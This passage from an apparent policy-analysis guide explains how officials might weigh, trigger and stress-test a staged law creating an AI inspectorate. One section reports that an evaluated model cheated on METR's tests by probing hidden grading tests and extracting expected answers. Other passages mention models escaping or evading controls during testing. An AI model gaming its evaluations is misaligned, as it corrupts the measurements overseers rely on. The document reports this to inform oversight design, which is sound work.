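| Wait | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Full inspectorate now | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Enabling law with staged powers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

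A minister who wants to minimise her largest possible regret would choose the staged law. It is the best policy only if progress continues, but it is never more than two points worse than the best. The staged law is also robust in the sense Lempert and colleagues use, because it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. This result agrees with the transport experts' move towards flexible options.

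### What probabilities change

The regret table doesn't account for probability, so a take-off counts as much as a slowdown, however unlikely the take-off may be. Suppose one colleague puts the chances of slow progress, continued progress and take-off at 80%, 15% and 5%, and another puts them at 20%, 50% and 30%. For the first colleague, the expected score of waiting is 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.0.

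| Policy | Expected score at 80%, 15%, 5% | Expected score at 20%, 50%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Full inspectorate now | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Enabling law with staged powers | 5.95 | 5.7 |

The first colleague should wait, and the second should choose the staged law. If the first is right, choosing the staged law anyway loses about one point on average, in exchange for protection against being wrong about the probabilities. If the second is right, waiting loses 2.1 points.

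The minister doesn't need exact probabilities to use these scores. They put waiting ahead of the staged law whenever the chance of slow progress is above 71%, and never when it is below 50%. Between those figures, the result depends on how likely a take-off is. The full inspectorate can beat the staged law only if a take-off is more than 33% likely. The official can therefore ask the minister whether she is more than 71% sure that progress will slow, which is easier to answer than a request for three percentages. A minister who is that sure has a good case for waiting, even if the staged law is described as "robust".

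### Who picks the scores and the futures

An official who prefers the staged law could produce the same table by choosing numbers that suit her, so it matters how wrong the scores have to be before the answer changes. In the regret calculation, a single score has to be wrong by at least three points before another policy can tie with the staged law. But two smaller errors together can put another policy ahead. If the full inspectorate should score 5 instead of 3 under slow progress, and the staged law should score 3 instead of 5 in a take-off, the full inspectorate's largest regret is smaller than the staged law's.

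The scale can matter even more. Regret compares points lost in one future with points lost in another, so a point must be worth the same in both. Suppose a point represents 100 million in the slow future but 10 billion in a take-off, because far more is at stake. The full inspectorate's five points of regret under slow progress are then worth 500 million, and the staged law's two points in a take-off are worth 20 billion. A minister who wants to minimise her largest regret in money should now build the full inspectorate. Scoring both futures from 0 to 10 therefore involves an unstated assumption about how much is at stake in each.

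Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose a colleague adds an international ban on training larger models, which scores 10 in a take-off and 0 in the other futures. Its largest regret is 8, so nobody chooses it. But the best score in a take-off is now 10, so the staged law's regret there rises from 2 to 5, and it ties with the full inspectorate.

Finally, the result depends on which futures someone chooses to include. Without the take-off column, waiting and the staged law both have a largest regret of 2. Leaving out probabilities therefore doesn't make the analysis neutral. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios then acts as a weighting. In one set of American emergency-planning scenarios they cite, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, so the list of what the country needed was also weighted towards terrorism.

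A similar exercise used scenarios about AI crises involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. The researchers listed 65 capabilities a government might need, and rated 13 of them in every scenario for usefulness, side effects and whether anything else could do the job. They then ranked the 13 under several decision rules, such as "helps without backfiring" and "counts only if it changes the course of the crisis". Getting public institutions to act and working jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the rule that counted only capabilities that changed the course of the crisis, getting institutions to act qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

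If most rules give the same ranking, a government can start work before ministers agree on how cautious to be. For the official, that would mean naming who leads in an AI emergency and getting to know counterparts abroad, both of which take few resources. But the evidence is thin. Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves, nobody rated any item more than twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Their ratings also raise a concern about the staged law. A government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. A law with dormant powers and no trained staff might therefore deserve a score well below 5 in a take-off.

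The official can limit her own influence by having supporters and opponents of an inspectorate score the policies, with a written reason for each score, before they see one another's scores. The minister should see where the two groups disagree as well as the averages.

### Thousands of futures by computer

The staged law might fail badly in a future that nobody in the workshop considered. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making (RDM) at RAND to search for such futures by computer.

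The idea grew out of an argument about what models are for. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, RAND had already built detailed simulations of combat. While the British fleet sailed south, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use that insight was. In RDM, analysts use a model to find out which assumptions would make a plan fail, which doesn't require the model to predict anything.

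The work goes in a cycle:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their aims, the options, the main uncertainties and how these are connected. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* stresses this shared start, because the analysis is meant to improve their conversation.
2. A computer model calculates how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
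3. Software looks for what the failures have in common.
4. The participants change the policy to deal with those failures, or decide which ones they can accept, and run the model again.

In an early example, Lempert and David Robalino compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly people learn about a new technology from each other. They kept 1,611 futures that reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in emissions by the middle of this century. Taxes alone did best where new technology spread easily or climate damage was small. In the other futures, taxes and subsidies together did best. The combination had small regrets in the futures where it did worse, whereas taxes alone had large regrets where they did worse. A computer search for further futures that would overturn this conclusion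 found none.

For the inspectorate, the official's analysts might vary the speed of AI progress, the share of developers that refuse access, the time needed to train inspectors and the damage an accident would cause. Suppose the staged law does badly in 1,900 of 10,000 futures, and in 1,600 of those, training inspectors takes longer than the time between the first warning and an AI take-off. The official would learn that faster training would improve the policy more than better access to laboratories. She couldn't conclude that the law has a 19% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the futures to cover the possibilities, not to match their likelihood.

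RAND has applied robust decision making (RDM) to one part of AI policy. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. Its model separates automation that replaces workers in new tasks from automation that improves already automated processes. All the best-performing combinations strongly encouraged improving automated processes, whatever the government's objective. Whether the government should also strongly encourage automating new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how fast automation spreads by itself.

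This is a good example of what RDM can produce, since it identifies one measure that seems safe to adopt now and two conditions to watch before adopting another. But the result is only as reliable as the economic model. Sytsma also calls for better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart in real firms, without which a government would struggle to encourage only one. His findings concern growth and inequality, so they don't help to decide whether to inspect developers.

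A study of self-driving cars had a more clear-cut result. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used 500 scenarios to compare allowing the cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting didn't save lives under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths, partly because early use lets the cars improve sooner. When one policy does at least as well as the others in every future, people can choose it without agreeing on how likely each future is. The result doesn't carry over to frontier AI, where a single failure could do far more damage than a car crash.

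The forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes models of this kind for AI governance. Its author knows of nobody building them, though Sytsma's work is a partial exception. Modelling the inspectorate's problem would be harder than modelling the economy, because there are decades of data on growth and wages but none on a take-off. Even a crude model could show the official which of her assumptions matter most, but she should try the two-hour workshop first.

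### Signposts and triggers

The staged law scores well only if its powers start at the right time. Each signpost therefore needs a trigger, a reading at which the government has agreed in advance to act. If the signpost is the level of a river, the trigger might be the height at which a town closes its flood gates. In the carbon study, the simulated government ended its subsidy once the new technology reached a set market share, or if the technology had failed to reach a lower share after a set number of years. Such triggers are easy to use because public agencies can measure market shares.

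Triggers for AI are more contentious. Several frontier developers have made if-then commitments, which require them to take a safety measure if a model has a dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Partnership on AI reports that some groups at the Washington workshop wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance, while others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. That history is a reason to write triggers into law before a crisis, but also a reason to doubt that parliaments will do so.

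Suppose that in early 2026 the official had drafted this clause: "The powers begin when METR estimates that an AI model has a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours." A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Forty hours is a working week, and the best estimate in February was 12 hours, so the clause would have looked precise and sensible.

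In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these cheating attempts.

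| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Has the model reached 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The developer's lawyers would quote the first row and the minister's lawyers the second. Both would be quoting METR accurately, but METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even before that, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more.

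METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. A minister could reasonably rely on that judgement, but the clause gave it no legal force.

The clause had other faults. METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish because the evaluation used confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. If new legal powers had depended on the number, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to object. Even if nobody had disputed the number, it might have been the wrong one to use. The Government Office for Science cautions that success at these software tasks doesn't imply equal autonomy elsewhere, so a model with a ten-hour horizon could endanger hospitals even if one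 with a hundred-hour horizon did not.

### Rules for a better trigger

METR's experience suggests several rules for the official's next draft:

1. **Settle the scoring in advance.** The law should name who takes the measurement and how they treat cheating, missing data and wide margins of error.
2. **Stay within the instrument's range.** A threshold of 40 hours is unwise when few of the test tasks take a person longer than eight.
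3. **Measure something close to the harm.** For this inspectorate, damage from escaped models and hospitals' dependence on AI are closer than skill at programming.
4. **Use sources that a developer can't block.** Court rulings, insurance claims and hospital surveys don't need its approval.
5. **Allow for the time needed to act.** If inspectors need three years to become useful, the trigger has to come at least three years before the danger.
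6. **Decide what happens when nobody can read the signpost.** Otherwise, a broken measurement has the same effect as good news.

The rule about timing conflicts with the wish for certainty. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* describes how hard it is to find signposts that catch real dangers, raise few false alarms and still leave time to prepare. Secrecy makes this harder because a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. For example, the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in stayed inside OpenAI for about two months.

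Requiring two signposts out of three can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each signpost has an 80% chance of appearing when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't. If they are independent, at least two appear in 90% of the real cases and 3% of the others. The advantage disappears if all three depend on the same test, because a model that cheats on that test could distort them all.

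The redrafted clause might require the minister to decide within 30 days whether to start the powers if any two of these things happen:

- Two separate testing bodies, at least one of them public, find that a model can evade the controls its developer uses during testing.
- A court or government report finds that an AI system under test has done at least $10 million of damage to an outside organisation.
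- A survey finds that more than half of the country's large hospitals couldn't do their main work for a week without AI.

If a developer refuses the tests for six months, the first condition counts as met, so refusing brings the powers closer to taking effect. The clause requires the minister to decide whether to start the powers, rather than starting them automatically. This protects the country from a faulty reading, but it also lets a reluctant minister say no, though she would have to give Parliament her reasons in writing. The official also adds a time limit, under which the powers lapse after five years unless Parliament renews them, so that the inspectorate doesn't continue indefinitely if it has nothing to find.

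## Finding the weak points of a plan as a group

The official's team now favours the staged law, but its members may find it hard to see the law's flaws because they designed the comparison in which it ranked first. Their training and duty to be impartial protect them against this less than they might expect.

### Biases among policy staff

*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) used an online survey to test 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), which then managed British foreign aid. Each person saw a randomly chosen version of each question.

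In the first experiment, a small table gave the results of a study, and the staff said which of two conclusions the results supported. Some read that the study was about a skin cream and others that it was about the minimum wage, but the numbers were the same. The researchers used numbers that mislead anyone who looks at only one row or one column. These invented figures work in the same way:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
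|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Didn't use it | 100 | 25 |

Only 67% of people who used the cream got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't. The cream can still seem to help, because twice as many users got better as got worse, and twice as many users as non-users got better.

Of the staff who read about the cream, 65% chose the right conclusion. Only 45% of those who read about the minimum wage did, which is worse than guessing. The staff's political views affected how they read the minimum wage results, but not the cream results. When the numbers showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, the strongest supporters of equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read them correctly. When the numbers showed that it helped the poor, the strongest supporters of income differences were 7.2 points less likely to do so. Staff with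 economics degrees did better on both versions, but the gap between the versions was no smaller for them.

Politicians can also misread evidence that conflicts with their views. *Behavioural Government* (Hallsworth, Egan and colleagues, 2018), a Behavioural Insights Team publication, describes a Danish experiment in which politicians compared a public school with a private one. Among the strongest supporters of public services, 92% answered correctly when the public school did better, but only 56% did when the private school did better.

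The second experiment by Banuri and colleagues tested framing bias. The staff imagined a disease that would infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. One would save 4,000 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The gamble was chosen by 22% of staff when the question gave the number of people saved, and by 65% when it gave the number who would die.

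The two versions weren't quite equivalent, because the first never said that everyone else would die. Banuri and colleagues think this omission made the gamble more attractive and so narrowed the gap. But a reader who took "4,000" to mean "at least 4,000" had a good reason to choose the safe option, which would have widened the gap.

Discussion corrected only one of these errors. At a staff retreat, 81 DfID economists answered the questions alone in the morning, and nearly all of them answered again in pairs in the afternoon. Their accuracy on the minimum wage question rose by 12%, though seeing the question a second time may have helped. Framing swayed the pairs just as easily as it had swayed individuals. One partner can show the other how to read a table, but there is no right answer about how much risk to accept. A World Bank brief on the same experiments adds that discussion removed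 the sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it, but Banuri and colleagues left that result out of their paper.

The official can therefore let her team argue freely about how long it takes to train an inspector. When the question is how much risk to accept, her paper should give each figure as both accidents prevented and accidents still expected.

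Telling officials about their biases isn't enough. Hallsworth and colleagues warn that people find it hard to notice their own biases, and that telling them to be less biased can make them more biased. To counter confirmation bias, they recommend "consider the opposite", which means asking whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. For example, a colleague who praises a report on escaped models should ask whether she would have trusted the same methods if the report had found no escapes.

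A plan can also fail without any obvious bias. Hallsworth and colleagues give the example of Britain's poll tax, a flat local tax that the government had to abandon at great cost. It went through all the usual committees and consultation papers. A member of the design team recalled that people were "seduced by the beautifully crafted, conceptually elegant papers". Ministers misjudged how the public would react and dropped the planned transition period. The staged law, with its three signposts and its rule for developers who refuse to cooperate, is also elegant, which could make its flaws easier to miss.

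### A premortem on the staged law

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. The American psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in 2007, and *The premortem*, an online chapter on the method, sets out his steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. She tells everyone to imagine that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they'd normally keep quiet about out of politeness.
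4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the leader, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The leader goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein gives an example from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

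The official gathers eight colleagues and tells them that it is June 2035, the law has failed and Parliament has opened an inquiry. After an hour they have about thirty reasons for the failure, including these five.

| What went wrong | Change to the law |
|---|---|
| The five-year limit ran from the day the law passed, so the powers lapsed before anyone used them | Count the five years from the day the powers begin |
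| The ministry cancelled the hospital survey to save money, so one signpost could never appear | Give the survey to the statistics office, and count the condition as met if the results are a year late |
| Two signposts appeared, but the minister said no because a developer was about to build a data centre in the country | Have a committee of Parliament publish its own advice first, and make the minister decide again every six months |
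| Developers paid twice as much as the inspectorate, which filled only 6 of its 30 posts | Exempt inspectors from the usual pay scale, and borrow staff from allied governments |
| Inspectors found a dangerous fault but had signed a confidentiality agreement, so they couldn't warn the hospitals | Give inspectors a legal right to warn anyone in danger, whatever they have signed |

The stress-test participants found none of these faults because they were thinking about the world in 2030, not about how a clause was drafted. The first fault would have been embarrassing because the team had added the time limit as a safeguard.

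### Does a premortem work?

According to *The premortem*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington reported an experiment in which people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, but the extra three could all be far-fetched. Yet people who recommend premortems often say that they improve the ability to identify reasons by 30%, and Klein's article credits the researchers with finding that the technique "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The Journal of Accountancy quotes Mitchell and her colleagues as writing only that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision-making".

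Klein later tested the full method with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. In 2010, they asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, under five conditions. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, perhaps only because it had further to recover. *The premortem* describes no check on whether the plan deserved less confidence, and if the plan was good, the exercise made the students' judgement worse.

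*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence than those who imagined that the plan had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference to their confidence.

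The best evidence about the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They also identified more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based, so the experiment tested their answers against events as well as expert opinion. However, 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size, and all the teams worked on the same plan.

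Reports on premortems in real projects are favourable but have no comparison group. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly helped teams identify risks. The reviewers were judging a method their own industry had already adopted.

### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports less encouraging results from three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so they can't change their question to fit the answer. Participants predicted basketball results (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or solved anagrams (85). Some imagined doing badly and gave reasons, as in a premortem.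 Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or weren't asked to imagine anything.

Imagining failure lowered people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led them to give more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer about their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results, such as doing research or changing a prediction.

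The official's colleagues could fall into the same habit. "The United States and China started a race" may well be a correct reason for the law's failure, but nobody in the room can do anything about it. A team that fills its list with such reasons could leave the meeting more pessimistic without having improved the law.

These participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, while Klein designed the premortem for teams. In a team, a cause that one person can't control may be another's job. The official can't set the inspectors' pay, for instance, but a colleague from the finance ministry can. It is therefore uncertain how far the results apply to her meeting. A study of real teams also raises doubts about whether teams act on what they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members, who on average found 17.8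 reasons why their video game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned overly complicated games, but few teams simplified their designs.

Gallop's teams did produce better changes, perhaps because recommending changes was part of their task. The official can likewise require somebody to respond to each reason on the list by proposing a change to the law or stating in writing why none is possible. She could also ask for at least half of the reasons to begin with "we". Nobody seems to have tested that rule, but it takes no extra time.

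She should also treat the results as provisional, because no full paper appears to have followed. Gandhi and colleagues have an entry in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings, and the work won a prize for practical implications that year. Gandhi's CV of October 2023 lists it under a new title, *Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, with a final field experiment under way. Her 2025 CV lists it only among her talks and awards. In August 2026, her page on the website of Wharton, her university's business school, did not include it with her research. Researchers leave papers unfinished for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the results were wrong, but other researchers can't yet check the full methods.

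### Writing before talking

A premortem allows people to criticise a plan, but they still have to do it in front of their boss. Hallsworth and colleagues use "group reinforcement" to mean people keeping quiet and going along with the majority even when they privately disagree. They cite the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that the groups discussing Britain's use of force had not challenged their own proposals enough. In their survey of 64 British civil servants, group reinforcement was one of the three problems respondents had seen most often, along with optimism and poorly directed attention. The respondents were volunteers, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

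As a remedy, they suggest an anonymous online form before and after each discussion, because people find it easier to resist pressure when they aren't face to face. Suppose three of the official's eight colleagues doubt that any developer will admit inspectors. If the director opens the meeting by praising the law, each of the three may think she is alone and say nothing. If they fill in a form first, the doubt appears three times before the director speaks. On the second form, after the meeting, people can write what they didn't dare to say during it.

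Collecting reasons anonymously is quicker than a Delphi, because it has no repeated rounds of scoring, and it fits easily into a premortem. In Klein's version, participants write in silence but then read their reasons aloud, which reveals who wrote what. If the organiser collects the reasons by form, a junior colleague can write "the minister lost her nerve" without having to say it to the minister's adviser. In a group of eight, people may still recognise each other's phrases, so the organiser should reword the answers. The organiser should also request an example with each reason, since nobody can ask an anonymous author to explain.

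### Red teams

A red team is a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan by thinking like an opponent. AI companies also use the term for testers who try to make a model misbehave, but here the target is a policy. The official could ask two colleagues to spend a week acting as lawyers for a foreign developer that wants to avoid inspection without breaking the law.

They might begin with the rule that a developer's refusal counts as a met condition after six months. A developer could keep the six months from running out by refusing for 179 days, admitting the testers for one afternoon and then refusing again. The official can close this gap by adding up all the days of refusal within two years, and by defining a test as whatever access the testers say they need. A premortem might have missed the gap, since most people explaining a failure don't check each clause for loopholes.

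Military red teams often come from outside. Hallsworth and colleagues see evidence in favour of red teams but warn that people tend to dismiss criticism from outsiders and accept it more readily from members of their own group. The leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center reacted that way to the outside team's scenarios. Hallsworth and colleagues therefore propose a "collaborative red team", in which part of the policy team splits off to criticise the plan while it is still taking shape. Its members will know the plan well but are also likely to share some of its assumptions. The official could have an outside lawyer advise the two insiders, who would then present the findings to the team as their own. Banuri and colleagues also suggest red teams as a possible remedy for bias among officials but didn't test them.

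### Judging a plan by similar plans

Premortems and red teams still depend on what people can imagine. In reference-class forecasting, a team instead sets aside the details of its plan and looks at how similar plans turned out. The team is using base rates, which forecasters learn about in training, to estimate a project's cost, length or chance of success.

The official's timeline puts the first useful inspection three years after the powers begin. To check this, she looks up how long ten other inspectorates took to reach that point when they also had to recruit scarce specialists. Suppose they took 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9 years. The median is 4.5 years, and only three of the ten took three years or less. To be about 80% sure of being ready in time, she should allow six years. Her colleagues will reply that this inspectorate is better planned than the others, but the people who planned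 those probably believed the same about their own.

If inspectors need six years instead of three, the law's triggers have to come three years earlier. Hallsworth and colleagues also recommend keeping two estimates throughout, a central one and one with high costs and little benefit, so that the minister still has the pessimistic figure when deciding. They want governments to extend reference-class corrections from infrastructure to social programmes. Where no data on similar projects exist, they suggest adding a standard correction for optimism to every estimate.

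The method fails for the question that worries the minister most, because a permanent loss of control over AI has no precedent. We also learn little from the years without one. If the chance had been 10% a year since the release of ChatGPT, there would still have been a 66% chance of four years without a loss of control (0.9⁴). At 0.1% a year, there would have been a 99.6% chance. Those four years therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. Even that ratio is too high, because today's models are far more capable than those of 2022 and a good record with the old ones may not apply to them.

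People can fill the gap by choosing a broader class, but then their choice determines the answer. An adviser who wants an inspectorate will compare frontier AI with nuclear power, while one who opposes an inspectorate will compare it with earlier office software. Both comparisons are partly right, and there is no rule for deciding which features of a technology matter most.

The official can do better by splitting the plan into parts, since most of them concern people and institutions that do have a history.

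| Question | Partial reference class | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| How long until inspectors are useful? | New inspectorates that needed scarce specialists | The technology changes while the inspectors are learning about it |
| Will a minister start dormant powers? | Other laws whose powers a minister had to bring into force | Few involved a danger that experts disagreed about so widely |
| Will foreign companies admit inspectors? | Medicine regulators that visit factories abroad | Customs officers can stop a drug at the border more easily than an online service |
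| Can late control still work? | Cars, aircraft and nuclear power | Harm from AI may be sudden or irreversible |
| How often do models escape during tests? | The break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 | The cases are few, and developers chose what to investigate and publish |

She should use several reference classes for each question and show the minister the range of answers. If new inspectorates take two to nine years, and medicine regulators took four to seven to begin inspections abroad, a plan that depends on three years is optimistic by either standard.

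The law could enlarge only one of the reference classes, escapes during tests. At present, outsiders learn mainly about escapes that did enough damage to become public, and they don't know how many tests developers ran without trouble. The official adds a clause requiring any developer that sells to the country's hospitals or banks to report every escape, including harmless ones, and the number of tests it ran. If a developer reports 12 escapes in 4,000 tests one year and 30 in 5,000 the next, the rate has doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%. Inspectors would then have a base rate for escapes, but still none for a permanent loss of control.

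## Getting decision-makers to act on distant risks

The official has repaired the staged law and now needs the minister to take it to Parliament by June 2027. The minister may agree with every figure in the official's paper and still leave the law to the next government.

### Why distant risks lose

Suppose the minister expects to keep her job for three more years and accepts that there is a 5% chance of an accident costing 10 billion by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 1.1% over those three years. The inspectors can't do useful work before the end of 2032, and the chance of an accident in the remaining eight years is about 2.9%. If they were certain to prevent it, the country could expect to save 290 million for a cost of 100 million. That is a good bargain, but her government would pay much of the cost, and all of the savings would come under her successors.

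Politicians who prevent an accident may get no thanks, because nobody notices an accident that didn't happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared American presidential votes in each county with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Voters may not have known about the preparations, since relief gets on television and a stronger flood wall doesn't. Those voters had at least seen floods before, whereas an AI inspectorate would prepare for something that no voter has experienced.

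A minister may also feel that a long-range AI risk has little to do with her, which psychologists call psychological distance. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, an event can be distant because it is far in the future, happens far away, affects strangers or may never happen, and people think about distant events more abstractly. Someone going on holiday next year thinks about resting, but the day before leaving they think about finding their passport. An AI accident in 2036 that starts in a foreign laboratory, harms strangers and may not happen is distant in all four ways.

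Describing the harm close to home, for example as a week of cancelled operations at the hospital in the minister's constituency, may not persuade decision-makers to act. Adrian Brügger and colleagues reviewed research on climate change in 2015 and found that stressing nearby effects had not produced the expected rise in support for action. A local example can also mislead, because a vivid accident seems more likely than it is. An official briefing the minister can still use the hospital to explain what an accident would mean, as long as she also gives her experts' estimate of its probability.

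Large numbers persuade people less than they should, because people respond weakly to the size of a problem, a bias called scope insensitivity. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People also respond to the proportion of lives saved, even when the number is what matters. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people valued saving 4,500 refugees more highly in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000.

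Respondents to the bird survey did not have to pay the amounts they gave, and some may have been expressing general support for wildlife instead of naming a price. But ministers read one paper at a time, much as each respondent saw only one number of birds. People notice differences in size better when they can compare two amounts directly, so the official could describe an accident that closes one hospital for a week alongside one that closes forty, and ask how much more the minister would spend to prevent the larger one.

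### How people judge human extinction

The most extreme AI risk also raises the question of whether people think the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would rule out everything that later generations might have done.

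In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge human extinction, using about 2,500 participants from the British and American public and British universities. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Most thought extinction was bad and that humanity should prevent it, but only about a quarter of the members of the British public who answered the basic question chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

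The researchers then changed the question to find out why. When the victims were zebras, a little under half of participants thought the last step was the greater. The result was similar when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the original question, participants seem to have focused on immediate deaths, which are less prominent in both new versions. More participants also judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew their attention to the long-term future, and about three-quarters did when that future was extremely good.

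These experiments show that an argument about future generations depends heavily on what readers expect the future to be like, and the official can't settle that for the minister. The experiments didn't mention AI, and the answers don't show that most people are mistaken. Someone may reasonably care more about people who exist than about people who might exist, and philosophers disagree about this too.

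She doesn't need to, because the case for prevention can rest on the immediate deaths alone. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was about 0.4%, and the experts' was about 3%. For a population of 8 billion, those figures correspond to 32 million and 240 million expected deaths. Someone who gives no extra weight to extinction still has a strong reason to reduce a risk of either size, if a policy can do so. Surveys of moral views can't establish whether an inspectorate in a mid-sized country could reduce it.

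### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The minister's adviser may object that extinction shouldn't be in the paper at all. AI systems already make biased decisions, help criminals commit fraud and spread false information. On this view, talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. It also suits developers, who would rather have a debate about imaginary machines than rules for their current products. *Nature* made a version of this argument in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

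Part of the objection is a psychological claim, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then gave their views on different risks.

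People who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. All the groups worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. If people had a fixed amount of concern, the headlines should have reduced their other worries, and a sizeable drop would have been easy to see in a sample this large. So the simplest form of the objection, that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about bias or fraud, looks wrong.

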